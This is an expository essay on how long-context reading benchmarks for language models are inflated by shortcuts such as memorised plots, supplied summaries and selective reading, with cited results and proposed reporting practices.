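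Correlation between answers about the same book increases the standard error by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of questions per book and *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would double for NoCha's four books and rise by about 40% for ten books with ten questions each. Spreading 100 questions over more books therefore reduces the standard error more than adding questions about the same few.

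More questions would still help. If about a quarter of the answers change between two runs, a test needs around 560 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. PRELUDE has enough, but NoCha's public part doesn't.

### Other models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the full audit with a 2026 model. *ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer small models on three of the benchmarks. Given the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.9% on InfiniteBench, 62.5% on DetectiveQA and 64.9% on NoCha, and GPT-5 nano scored 76.8%, 62.5% and 60.4%. On InfiniteBench and NoCha, both did worse with the text than GPT-4o did without it. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, and auditing either model would require running it without the text.

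The nearest thing to a rerun is in the main part of the PRELUDE paper. Yu and colleagues tested several models on the 100 human-study items without the books, running each model three times. With the same human score of 82, the room left for three of them is:

| | No-document accuracy | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in the audit | 56.0 | 81% |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | 59.7 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0 | 53% |
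| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7 | 42% |

So PRELUDE's most impressive figure falls by about half with a stronger model. The other benchmarks' figures would probably fall too, so this doesn't show that PRELUDE is worse than they are. The stronger model may also score higher because it is better at judging whether a backstory suits a character, rather than because it remembers the story.

Yu and colleagues also gave these models about 20,000 tokens of retrieved passages. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59.7% with no document to 62.0% with the passages, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 65.0% to 66.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best no-document score, fell from 68.7% to 63.3%.

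## When answering from condensed text counts as a shortcut

A model that scores well in the summary control can answer from condensed text. Answering that way is a shortcut only if it skips the ability that the score is supposed to measure, so we also have to know what people claim the score shows.

Suppose a library wants software that answers visitors' questions about famous novels. It gives a model a plot summary of each book, and the model gets 90% of the test questions right. This result is valid if the library will supply the same summaries when visitors use the software. But the summaries are a shortcut if the model's developer cites the 90% as evidence that the model can connect distant parts of a novel, because whoever wrote the summaries had already made those connections.

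### Who did the condensing

The model in the library was given the summaries, so it didn't have to read the novels, decide what mattered or connect distant passages.

A model that writes its own summary still has to connect distant passages, but it does so before it sees the question. For example, it might read the novel one chapter at a time, take notes, and later answer from the notes alone. To name Judge Rehn, it has to write down the missing fingers in chapter 2, keep that detail in its notes for the next 27 chapters, and recognize it in chapter 30. The answer may then be in a single sentence of the notes, but the model connected passages 71,000 words apart to write that sentence, so a correct answer is still evidence of long-range reasoning.

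Answering from notes is a shortcut if the notes didn't come from reading the document. A model that already knows a famous novel can write its notes from memory, so these tests also need a control in which the model gets no document. If one model takes the notes and another answers from them, the score reflects the performance of both.

The task also depends on when the model gets the question. If, before reading, it is asked who left Clara at the ferry house, it can look for a man with two fingers missing. If it gets the question only after reading, it must have retained that detail without the question to guide it.

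### OpenAI's book summaries

OpenAI tested self-made summaries on NarrativeQA in 2021, when its models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize entire novels in stages:

1. Software cut the book into chunks that fitted the model.
2. The model condensed each chunk to roughly a fifth to a tenth of its length. It also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, to give it some idea of the story so far.
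3. Software joined neighboring summaries, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarized the result.
4. The process continued until one summary remained.

The study aimed to find out how people can supervise work that is too long for them to check in full. People wrote example summaries and chose between pairs of the model's attempts. They judged each attempt only against the text it directly condensed, so nobody had to read the whole book.

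For NarrativeQA, Wu and colleagues gave the summaries to a separate question-answering model, UnifiedQA, which never received the stories. In one run it got the final summary. In another it got all the summaries from one level down, joined together. The table also includes an earlier system that retrieved passages from the stories:

| What the answering model got | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Final summary | 18.47 |
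| Summaries from one level down | 21.03 |
| Summaries from one level down, by a smaller summarizer | 17.01 |
| Retrieved passages (earlier system) | 32.0 |

The longer, lower-level summaries worked better than the final one. Each round of condensing loses detail, and Wu and colleagues report that mistakes at the lower levels compound at higher ones. The final summary was also limited to 384 tokens, while the Wikipedia summaries the questions were based on average about 650, so it probably left out many of the events the questions cover. The final summary's score of 18.47 is not far above the 16.83 that Mou and colleagues' BART model got with no text, although the comparison is rough because the models differ.

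Wu and colleagues used the questions to find out how much their summaries retained, so the answering model should see only the summaries. Answering from them would be a shortcut if someone cited the score as evidence that UnifiedQA can understand a novel.

The errors a model made when summarizing books show why condensing a book is itself a test of long-range reasoning. In a mystery, an early detail may turn out to matter only after the summary of its chapter has left it out. A gradual build-up of love or resentment can disappear because each hint is too minor for a chapter summary. The model also misread passages for lack of context. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal.

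More recent systems use their own summaries more selectively, but the summaries can still hurt performance. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) tested two of these systems in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*. RAPTOR groups related passages, summarizes each group, summarizes the summaries, and searches all the levels. ReadAgent writes a short gist of each page and uses the gists to choose which pages to reread. Simply retrieving original passages and putting them back in document order matched or beat both systems on three benchmarks, including NarrativeQA.

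The most direct evidence is that RAPTOR consistently did better without its summaries. On InfiniteBench, Laitenberger and colleagues got 93.1% with plain retrieval of up to 30,000 tokens, 2 to 8 points more than with the two summarizing systems. The 93.1% is less impressive given that the same family of model, GPT-4o, scored 77% with no text in Yu and colleagues' audit. The methods can still be usefully compared, because all of them used GPT-4o to answer.

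### Reading only parts of the source

A model can also leave the source uncondensed and read only the parts it selects. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents, which are models that work in steps and use tools. They stored each long text as one or more files and gave the agent the question and the file names. The agent searched the files for words and read the text around the matches, at most 8,000 characters at a time. When its conversation reached a set length, usually 12,000 tokens, it wrote a recap and started again with only its instructions, the question and the recap.

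In the comparison runs, the model was supposed to get the full text at once. Three of the benchmarks use realistic documents: LongBench v2, LOONG and AA-LCR. In the other four, the makers hid facts in long stretches of unrelated text. The table gives scores in percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol:

| | Opus, full text | Opus, selective | GPT, full text | GPT, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
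| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (average score) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER (recall) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (exact match) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Across all the settings tested, selective reading changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +40.0 points for Opus and between +1.0 and +30.9 for GPT. On LongBench v2 and LOONG, the length of Opus's conversations stayed in much the same range, apart from some outliers, even when one document was many times longer than another. The agents rarely needed their recaps, with a median of zero or one per question in these runs, so the results are much more informative about selective reading than about condensed notes.

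Belcak and colleagues conclude that the tasks need little of their text, despite the long inputs. This fits the median scope of 0.66% that Qin and colleagues measured across other benchmarks. The size of the gains is harder to interpret, for three reasons:

- Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and the RULER texts had 256,000 or 500,000. Its full-text score therefore can't be a fair measure of reading the full text. But GPT's window holds just over a million tokens, and it still gained 31 points.
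- The agents often wrote much more before answering. On AA-LCR, Opus produced fewer than 500 tokens per question with the full text and about 3,000 when reading selectively, so part of its 19-point gain may come from the extra working. This can't explain the RULER result, where GPT wrote less when it read selectively.
- The LongBench v2 comparison may not involve a full reading at all. Its texts run from 8,000 to about 2 million words, but the full-text runs averaged only about 35,000 new tokens per question for Opus and 18,000 for GPT. If those runs also read selectively, it's no surprise that the scores hardly differ.

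Retrieval doesn't always beat reading the full text. *SagaScale* found that when novels fit in the model's context window, providing the full text beat retrieval by 4.4 to 10.9 points on average.

Even if we accept the gains in full, they don't show that the evidence lies close together. An agent could answer the question about Clara by searching for "ferry house", reading about the stranger's missing fingers in chapter 2, and then searching for "fingers", which would return the passage with the judge at dinner. The agent might read only 1,000 words in total but would have connected passages 71,000 words apart.

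Something similar happened in a LOONG question about which of three papers cite one another. The agent searched two of the papers for the title of the third and found it in a reference list. It then opened the beginning of that file to identify the citing paper, and it needed both passages to answer the question.

Counting-Stars is an even clearer case, because it scatters 32 numbers through most of the document and the model has to recover them all. Both models still did better with a 16,000-token limit than with the full text. These results are good evidence that a model can often do without a long *window*, but they don't show how many of the questions require long-range reasoning.

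### What short notes can't keep

Belcak and colleagues describe a task that an agent is bound to fail if it relies on condensed notes. The agent has a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result. Its notes have a fixed maximum size, and after many tosses someone asks for the result of one of them, say the 412th.

The notes must eventually fail because there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences of *n* tosses but only 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible notes of *k* bits. If *k* is smaller than *n*, at least two sequences must produce the same note, however well the model summarizes. Those sequences differ on at least one toss, and anyone who has only the note will give the same answer about that toss for both, so one of the answers will be wrong.

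If the agent knows in advance that the question will be about toss 412, it needs to keep only one bit. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this with a setup in which one person has the text and another has the question. The first sends a single message, and the second must answer from it. If a summary has to be ready before the question arrives, the shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is also the shortest message that does so.

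In one test, Anthropic's commercial tool for condensing conversations was given a list of 15,000 items and told that the only questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The accuracy of the answers was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a data structure designed for such lookups, made substantially fewer errors at the same size. The tool lost the information even though it had been told what kind of question to expect, so we shouldn't assume that a model's notes retain as much as their length allows.

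Belcak and colleagues propose saving every coin toss in a file that the agent can search, so that it can look up toss 412 when someone asks. To count the heads, the agent would have to read every toss, but it could read one page at a time and keep only a running count. Even a question that depends on the entire source may therefore need very little text in the context window at once.

Some questions can't be answered from a running total. OOLONG-Pairs asks for all the pairs of entries in a list that meet some condition, so the model has to consider nearly every combination. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let GPT-5 write programs that divided the text into pieces and called a language model on each. Its F1 score was between 58.0 and 76.0, depending on how many levels of calls they allowed, compared with 0.1 when GPT-5 had the whole text in its context window.

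An agent that summarizes its context whenever the window fills up also scored 0.1. The summaries may not explain that score, because the inputs had only 32,000 tokens and GPT-5's window holds 272,000, so the agent may never have needed to summarize. The test also had only 20 questions. On questions about computer code, some with inputs of millions of tokens, the same kind of agent scored 58.0, close to the 62.0 that Zhang and colleagues got with one level of calls. Each of those questions depends on a fixed number of files, so a summary can safely drop most of the rest.

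*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports results on a related test that requires the model to combine information from across the text. GPT-5 scored 59.22% with the full text, 64.38% with recursive calls, and 71.75% with a coding agent. The texts averaged 629,000 tokens, so many wouldn't have fitted in the model's context window, which puts the full-text run at a disadvantage. But the other two methods scored higher without ever having the whole text in context.

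### Finding the evidence and needing a lot of it

Goldman and colleagues object to the label "long-context", and their reasons help explain which abilities a test stops measuring when the text is condensed. They separate how hard the necessary information is to find from how much of it there is. Their hardest question about the New York City entry is what makes the city prominent on the world stage. To answer, a reader has to pick out many facts from all over the page, none of them labeled as a reason for prominence.

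A good search tool makes the evidence easier to find, but the reader still has to read all of it. A summary can also reduce the amount of reading, because its writer has already chosen and combined the facts.

Goldman and colleagues surveyed existing tests in 2024 and found few that both required a lot of text and made the relevant information hard to find. Searching for a planted sentence requires little text. Finding the most common words in a document requires all of it, but nothing is hidden. Summarizing a book is harder in both respects, but the datasets they found used texts of no more than about 20,000 tokens. Goldman and colleagues describe these classifications as subjective. Still, the needle-style tests, where Belcak and colleagues saw most of their largest gains, require only small amounts of text, so success on them is weak evidence about performance on questions like the one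 on the city's prominence.

Besides scope and dispersion, Qin and colleagues measured reasoning depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. The question about Clara has a depth of two in the novel, because the reader has to look up both men's hands before comparing them, and a depth of one in the plot summary.

For texts of the same length, the average score falls by an estimated 2.14 points from a question that needs a fairly small share of the text to one from the same dataset that needs a fairly large share. The equivalent drop is 1.60 points for depth and 1.10 for how widely the evidence is spread. A similar increase in length lowers the score by 1.66 points. None of these effects is large, but length clearly isn't the only thing that makes a question hard, and a summary can make a question easier in all of these ways at once.

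### Does only the answer matter?

People who use these systems can reasonably argue that a correct answer counts even if the system read only part of the document. A lawyer who asks about a contract wants the right answer, and using an index to find it isn't considered cheating. Selective reading is also cheaper. Belcak and colleagues estimate that it cuts costs by a factor of between 4 and 233 on their long-input tests, assuming that providers pass on the lower cost of short contexts. On this view, a benchmark that bans searching tests a way of working that users wouldn't choose.

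One reason to isolate an ability is that, as Goldman and colleagues argue, people extend conclusions from one kind of task to another when very different tasks share a label. A model that is excellent at finding a sentence about revenue may then get credit for understanding how a company's strategy changed over 300 pages. They call retrieval tasks relevant and useful in many common situations, but object to treating success on them as evidence of a harder ability.

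I expect the two sides to agree about most supplied summaries. Even a user who cares only about right answers should distrust a score that depended on a synopsis, unless one will be available in practice, as it would be for a famous novel but not for a contract signed last week. Notes and searches don't have this problem, because a model can make notes on a new document or search it just as it did in the test. The remaining disagreement is about what to call the ability behind the score.

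The table sets out the verdicts, assuming that the no-document control has ruled out memory:

| Claim about the score | Supplied summary | The model's own notes | Selective reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system answers questions about long documents correctly | Shortcut, unless users will have such summaries | Not a shortcut | Not a shortcut |
| The model can find what matters in a long text | Shortcut | Not a shortcut | Not a shortcut, if the model chooses what to read |
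| The model can connect distant evidence | Shortcut, if the summary states the connection | Not a shortcut, if the model made the connection itself | Not a shortcut, if the answer needs passages that lie far apart |
| The model can use a very long input all at once | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |

When an agent reads selectively, a tester can check the claim about distant evidence directly, because the agent leaves a record of every passage it opened. Steps 4 and 5 of the tracing procedure then show which of those passages were needed for the answer and how far apart they are.

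## What shortcuts do to a reasoning score

If a model answers some questions by a shortcut and others by long-range reasoning, its average score mixes two abilities. Suppose a proxy context is enough for a share *s* of a benchmark's questions. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on those questions and *r* its accuracy on the rest. The overall score is

*A* = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*r*.

For a claim about long-range reasoning, only *r* matters, but people usually see only *A*.

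### Inflation

If a shortcut is enough to answer 60% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice benchmark (*s* = 0.6), a model that gets 90% of those right (*a* = 0.9) and 30% of the rest right (*r* = 0.3) scores 0.54 + 0.12 = 66%. That is a respectable score for a model that can barely do the questions that need distant passages, since guessing would get 25% of them right.

Now suppose the next version of the model uses the proxies better, and *a* rises to 0.95. The score rises 3 points to 69%, with no gain in long-range reasoning. To add the same 3 points through reasoning, the developers would have to raise *r* by 7.5 points, because on this benchmark a one-point rise in *a* adds 1.5 times as much to the score as a one-point rise in *r*.

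Karpinska and colleagues tested commercial models of 2024 on NoCha, a benchmark of true and false claims about novels, using claim pairs that annotators had sorted by the evidence they need. With the full books, the models got both claims right in 59.8% of the pairs that need one or two sentences, 47.6% of those that need a longer passage and 41.6% of those that need the whole book. About an eighth of the pairs are in the first group and nearly half are in the last, so the average is about 46%. If those two shares were swapped, the same models would average about 53%.

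It's tempting to rearrange the formula and calculate *r* from the headline score:

*r* = (*A* − *s*·*a*) / (1 − *s*).

This estimate of *r* is unreliable unless we know *s* very precisely. With a score of 66% and *a* = 0.9, *r* is 42% if *s* is 0.5, 30% if *s* is 0.6 and 10% if *s* is 0.7. Tracing a sample of 100 questions gives *s* to within about ten points, so *r* could be anywhere in that range. It's much better to trace the questions first and then score the model directly on the ones with no proxy.

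Even then, the accuracy of *r* is limited by how well the search finds proxies. If the model remembers the book, some of its correct answers on the remaining questions will come from memory. *a* may also include some long-range reasoning, because a model can read the whole book even when a synopsis would have been enough.

### Two models that swap places

Shortcuts can also change which model comes first. Here are two invented models on benchmarks with different shares of proxy-answerable questions:

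| | *a* | *r* | Score if *s* = 0.6 | Score if *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 95% | 30% | 69.0% | 49.5% |
| Model N | 85% | 40% | 67.0% | 53.5% |

Model N is ten points better on the questions that need distant passages, but it comes second on the first benchmark. The two models tie when

*s* = Δ*r* / (Δ*a* + Δ*r*),

where Δ*a* is M's lead on the proxy-answerable questions and Δ*r* is N's lead on the others. Here both leads are ten points, so M wins whenever more than half of the questions have a proxy. If N's lead in reasoning were only two points, M would win once *s* passed one-sixth.

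### Flat scores on longer documents

Shortcuts can keep a score steady as documents get longer, so a steady score doesn't by itself show that a model can handle length, though developers sometimes cite it as evidence. A remembered synopsis is the same whether the novel has 50,000 words or 500,000, and an answer in one easily found passage is roughly as easy to get from a long document as from a short one.

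Suppose a model's accuracy on questions with shortcuts (*a*) stays at 90%, while its accuracy on the rest (*r*) falls from 40% on short books to 30% on long ones. If 60% of the questions have shortcuts (*s* = 0.6), the overall score falls from 70% to 66%. If 90% do (*s* = 0.9), it falls from 85% to 84%, a difference too small to notice in a test of a few hundred questions. In both cases, the model has lost a quarter of its accuracy on the questions without shortcuts and, if each has four options, two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

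A longer document contains more passages that resemble the right one, so *a* may fall as well. A falling score therefore doesn't prove that the questions need long-range reasoning, either.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A model might name Judge Rehn as the man who left Clara at the ferry house just because he's the most prominent older man in the novel. The answer is correct, so it gets full marks. People can catch such cases by reading the model's explanation and calculating reasoning accuracy, the share of questions for which both the answer and the stated reasons are right.

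Yu and colleagues did this by hand for PRELUDE, in which a model judges whether an invented backstory fits a novel. The table shows results on the 100 items they also gave to people, in percent:

| | Text supplied | Answer right | Answer and reasoning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Books they knew | 82 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 68.7 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 65.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retrieved passages | 66.3 | 47 |
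| DeepSeek-R1 | Retrieved passages | 66.0 | 47 |
| Qwen3-235B | Retrieved passages | 64.0 | 45 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Web pages | 63 | 51 |

People had valid grounds for nearly all their correct answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, without access to the book, had them for fewer than two-thirds. The comparison is slightly approximate because the answer scores for all the models except Deep Research are averages of three runs, but the reasoning check covers only the most accurate run. That run had at least the average number of correct answers, so the true gap is probably a little wider.

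Of the systems in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best answers and the worst reasoning, while Deep Research has the worst answers and the best reasoning. Their reasoning scores differ by only 8 items in 100, which could be chance, but this is still a good reason not to assume that the two measures rank models in the same order.

The correction for guessing needs no human readers, but it doesn't reliably give the same information. With two options, it turns Gemini's 68.7% into 37%, not far from the 43% that Yu and colleagues found. It is further off for DeepSeek-R1 without the book, turning 65% into 30% when the real figure was 47%, and for people, turning 82% into 64% when the real figure was 79%. The correction assumes that every wrong answer has a matching lucky guess, but people mostly went wrong by overlooking something, so they had few lucky guesses to subtract.

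In one of the paper's examples, an invented backstory for Taishi Ci, a warrior in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, has him rescue Wu Anguo, a gate captain from Beihai, who rewards him with a treatise on military strategy. The model correctly answered that this contradicts the novel. Its reason was that Wu Anguo appears only in a battle at Hulao Pass, so he couldn't have held a post in Beihai, but he fought in that battle on behalf of Beihai. The annotators' reason was that the gift is out of character, because the novel presents both men as fighters with no sign of strategic skill. The task has only two possible answers, so a model gets the same credit whether its reason for objecting is good or bad.

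Karpinska and colleagues found the same problem in NoCha. Three of them checked the models' explanations for claims about seven books they had read. Among the claims each model labelled correctly, the share with a faulty explanation was 16.9% for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% for GPT-4o, 28.3% for Gemini Pro 1.5, 45.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65.9% for Gemini Flash 1.5. The samples are small, at 41 to 77 claims per model, but the differences between the best and worst models are too large to be chance. In one case, GPT-4o rightly rejected a claim about whom a character called to dispose of a body, but supported its answer partly with a quotation that isn't in the book.

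More recent evidence comes from short texts. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) had people check the reasoning of ten models step by step, on questions about sets of passages and on logic questions from exams. When at least one step lacked support in the text, the final answer was still right 49.5% of the time. This doesn't estimate how often models get things right for bad reasons, partly because the test set consists of cases on which three judging models disagreed, so it leans towards hard ones. The figure is also the share of flawed reasoning that ends in a right answer, whereas the NoCha figures are shares of right answers that have a flawed explanation.

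Pham and colleagues distinguish between whether the text supports a step and whether that step reflects how the model reached its answer. Either can be true without the other, which limits what any of these checks can establish. For example, a model could recall the plot of a famous novel and then find a suitable passage to cite. Reasoning accuracy can identify answers with bad grounds, but it can't rule out a shortcut when the grounds are good. The check should therefore include questions that the model got wrong in the no-document control and right with the book.

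### When the full text hides an ability

Shortcuts have made models look better at reasoning than they are. A score on the full text can also make a model look worse than it is, if it can do the reasoning but loses track of the facts in a long input.

The most detailed evidence comes from ProxyCoT, a training method that Li and colleagues published in May 2026. They used questions from HotpotQA and from SciTrek, which the same team built. For SciTrek, the proxy for the full text was a written description of each article's metadata. It averaged 659 tokens, compared with 83,018 for the full articles. For HotpotQA, the proxy was the few Wikipedia sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. These averaged 301 tokens, compared with 77,764 for the whole articles.

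Without further training, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large open-weight model, answered 85.6% of the SciTrek questions correctly from the proxies and 48.8% from the full text. Li and colleagues then tried to close this gap in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in two stages:

1. The small model practised on the proxies by reinforcement learning. It attempted each question several times, and training made the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. This is cheap, because the texts are so short.
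2. Li and colleagues collected the trained model's working on the proxies. They then gave the model the full articles and trained it to write out the same working.

In a simpler version, the large model wrote the working from the proxies, and the small model learned to reproduce it from the full text. The table shows the results on SciTrek, as the percentage of exact matches:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Proxy | Full text |
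|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 30.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the full text | 66.1 | 32.9 |
| Copying the large model's working from the full text | 45.8 | 31.6 |
| Copying the large model's working from proxies | 67.8 | 38.8 |
| Stage 1 only | 91.5 | 29.0 |
| Both stages | 88.5 | 46.5 |

With both stages, the small model came within about two points of the large one on the full text. It also wrote an average of 617 tokens before answering, down from 1,744 before training. The method also raised Gemma3-4B's score from 3.0% to 43.7%. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B rose from 44.5% to 52.7%.

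Stage 1 alone, which trained the model on the proxies, raised the proxy score by 24 points but slightly lowered the full-text score. So a high score on short versions of the questions doesn't guarantee a better score on the long ones. The model also had to learn to find the same facts in the articles.

The original score of 30.8% partly understated what the model could do. The model could already answer two-thirds of the questions from the proxies, so most of its failures on the full text can't have come from not knowing how to sort or compare numbers. But training can create abilities as well as reveal existing ones, and much of what the model learned may be specific to scientific papers. On Loong, another benchmark, its score rose from 24.9 to 42.5 out of 100 on questions about academic papers, but only from 37.8 to 40.8 on questions about financial reports.

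### What the gap isolates

When a model answers the same questions from a summary or excerpt and from the full text, the difference between its scores reflects the combined effect of everything the shorter text lets it avoid, including finding the evidence, ignoring similar passages and handling a long input. Attributing the whole gap to length assumes that both conditions require the same reasoning, an assumption Li and colleagues make explicitly.

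Models given SciTrek's full articles reportedly often set out a sensible plan and then invent the specific facts they need to carry it out. The same models were much more accurate at each step when given proxies for the articles.

But SciTrek's proxies also make the task easier by stating the numbers of authors and references, which a reader of the articles has to count. Given the raw lists instead, the small model got only 24.6% right even after training, less than the untrained model scored on the full text. Much of SciTrek's gap therefore seems to come from turning lists into counts, which is part of the task but has little to do with length.

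The assumption is safer for HotpotQA, because its proxies are sentences copied from the articles:

| HotpotQA accuracy, no further training | Proxy | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 92.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 93.2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.3 | 44.5 |

The three models score within two points of each other on the proxies, so a tester would have no reason to prefer one. They are up to 16 points apart on the full text, where the model that came first on the proxies is ten points behind the leader. In the proxies, someone has already selected and combined the right sentences, so the full-text gap also reflects the difficulty of finding them.

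NoCha provides another comparison, this time with the original evidence left unchanged. Karpinska and colleagues tested claims about individual short stories, first with only the relevant story and then with the entire collection, about 129,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus lost as much as 44.5 points with the whole collection, while the two Gemini models were fairly robust to the extra stories. A tester who ran only Claude on the collections could easily have mistaken a problem with irrelevant text for a problem with reasoning.

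*Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* offers a simple way to divide up the gap. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026), which deals with questions about long chat histories, uses the approximation

P(correct) ≈ P(evidence sufficient) × P(correct | evidence sufficient).

If we take Qwen3-235B-Thinking's proxy score on SciTrek (0.856) as the second factor, the first is 0.488 / 0.856 = 0.57. This would mean that the model found enough evidence for 57% of the questions and, when it did, reasoned as well as it had on the proxy.

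That last condition is doubtful, because length alone can lower accuracy. In their strictest test, Du and colleagues blocked two small models from attending to the filler text, so that only the distance between the problem and the question changed. With 30,000 blocked tokens, accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points on every task. If length also damages the reasoning, the 57% is too low, because the calculation counts mistakes made after the search as search failures.

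Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to have the model copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem in a fresh prompt containing only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024, from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems. The first score evidently understated the model's mathematical ability. GPT-4o gained at most about 4 points from the same method on a different benchmark, so stronger models may have less hidden ability to recover.

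### Separating base ability from length

A model may do well on long documents simply because it's good at answering questions. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, try to remove this effect by comparing each model with itself. They build inputs of any chosen length by mixing the article that a question is about with unrelated articles of a similar kind. A model's base ability is its average score on short inputs:

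Base = (*S*<sub>2k</sub> + *S*<sub>4k</sub> + *S*<sub>6k</sub>) / 3,

where *S*<sub>2k</sub> is the score with 2,000 tokens, and so on. Their measure for a longer length *l*, which they call LongScore, is the relative change from that base:

*LC*<sub>*l*</sub> = (*S*<sub>*l*</sub> − Base) / Base.

A LongScore of −20% means that the model lost a fifth of its short-text score. The table shows averages over eight tasks and over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens:

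| | Base | Average on longer inputs | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The average on longer inputs ranks the models in the same order as their base scores, so it adds little to what a short test would show. LongScore ranks Llama-3.1-8B first, which makes sense because that model was designed for 128,000 tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues had to extend the Qwen models' context windows from 32,000. But it ranks Llama-3.2-1B second, even though that model has by far the lowest average. Someone choosing a model for long documents would still want Qwen2.5-14B over Llama-3.2-1B, so the LongScore ratio should accompany the raw scores, not replace them.

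The ratio also fluctuates when the base score is low, as Yang and colleagues warn. A model that drops from a base score of 5 to 3 has a LongScore of −40%. The ratio can also get worse when the long-text score barely changes. If we treat the SciTrek proxies as the short inputs, stage 1 of ProxyCoT moved Qwen3-4B's LongScore from −54% to −68%, almost entirely because the model improved on the proxies. Its full-text score fell by less than 2 points.

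Memory distorts the ratio in the opposite direction. Suppose a model scores 60 on short inputs and 45 on long ones, for a LongScore of −25%. If 30 points of each score come from answers it remembers, the part that depends on reading has fallen from 30 to 15, a loss of 50%. Yang and colleagues guard against this by discarding questions that a model can answer without the text.

When the evidence for a question is local, a model can have an excellent LongScore without any long-range reasoning. On questions about a single article, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.6% above its base at 128,000 tokens. The input had grown, but the evidence was still inside one article. Other models lost a lot on the same task, so ignoring the added articles is a real skill, but it is different from long-range reasoning.

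The contrast between tasks is clearer for Llama-3.1-70B. At 64,000 tokens, it had lost 1% of its base score at finding a particular passage and 84% at counting passages. Counting requires reading the whole input, but it also gets harder as the count rises, so length alone may not explain the 84% loss.

### What to print beside the headline score

A reader needs enough figures to work out where the headline number came from. Here is how they might look for an invented four-option benchmark of 1,000 questions, 600 of which have a proxy:

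| Figure | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, all questions | 66% | The headline score |
| No document, all questions | 35% | Shows how much the model can answer from memory and guessing |
| Summary control, all questions | 64% | Shows how far condensed text can replace the source |
| Full text, the 400 questions with no known proxy | 30% ± 4.5 | The best available estimate of *r* |
| Annotated evidence only, the same 400 questions | 80% | Shows whether the model can do the reasoning once it has the evidence |
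| Answer and reasoning both right, 100 of the 400 questions | 12% | Shows how many correct answers have valid grounds |

These figures show that the 66% is not a reasoning score. The model's 80% shows that it can draw most of the conclusions when it has the right passages, so its 30% mainly reflects trouble finding those passages or using them in a long text, rather than weak reasoning.

The margin of error matters most for the fourth row. With 400 questions, an accuracy of 30% is only just distinguishable from guessing at 25%. If the makers had traced only 100 questions with no proxy, the margin would be about 9 points and the result would be compatible with no reasoning. The margin would be wider still if several questions were about the same book.

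The report should also list which questions each score is based on. *SagaScale* gives results without the books, with two kinds of retrieval and with the full text, along with the share of answers its software couldn't read. But it tests each model only on the novels that fit in that model's window, and notes that scores for different models are not directly comparable as a result. Karpinska and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a second column of scores for the 354 claim pairs that all six commercial models had processed. GPT-4o scored 55.8% on everything it could process and 58.2% on the shared pairs. The difference is small, but the two Gemini models had refused to label about 48% of the claims, and without the second column readers couldn't have known whether those refusals had raised their scores.

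## Designing questions that a proxy cannot answer

Full reporting helps people interpret a score, but benchmark makers can also write questions that a proxy cannot answer. They usually do this by asking about something the short text leaves out. From the 600-word summary of the ferry-house novel, we learn that Judge Rehn left Clara at the ferry house and that his left hand is missing two fingers, but not when he lost them. So we might ask, "Had Judge Rehn already lost two fingers when he left Clara at the ferry house?"

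Nobody can answer that question from the summary, but it now identifies Rehn as the stranger, so a reader needs only chapter 2, where the stranger's fingers are missing. "Had Judge Rehn already lost two fingers when Clara was an infant?" is better, because the reader has to connect chapter 2 with the dinner in chapter 30. It is a yes-or-no question, though, so a model that guesses will still be right half the time.

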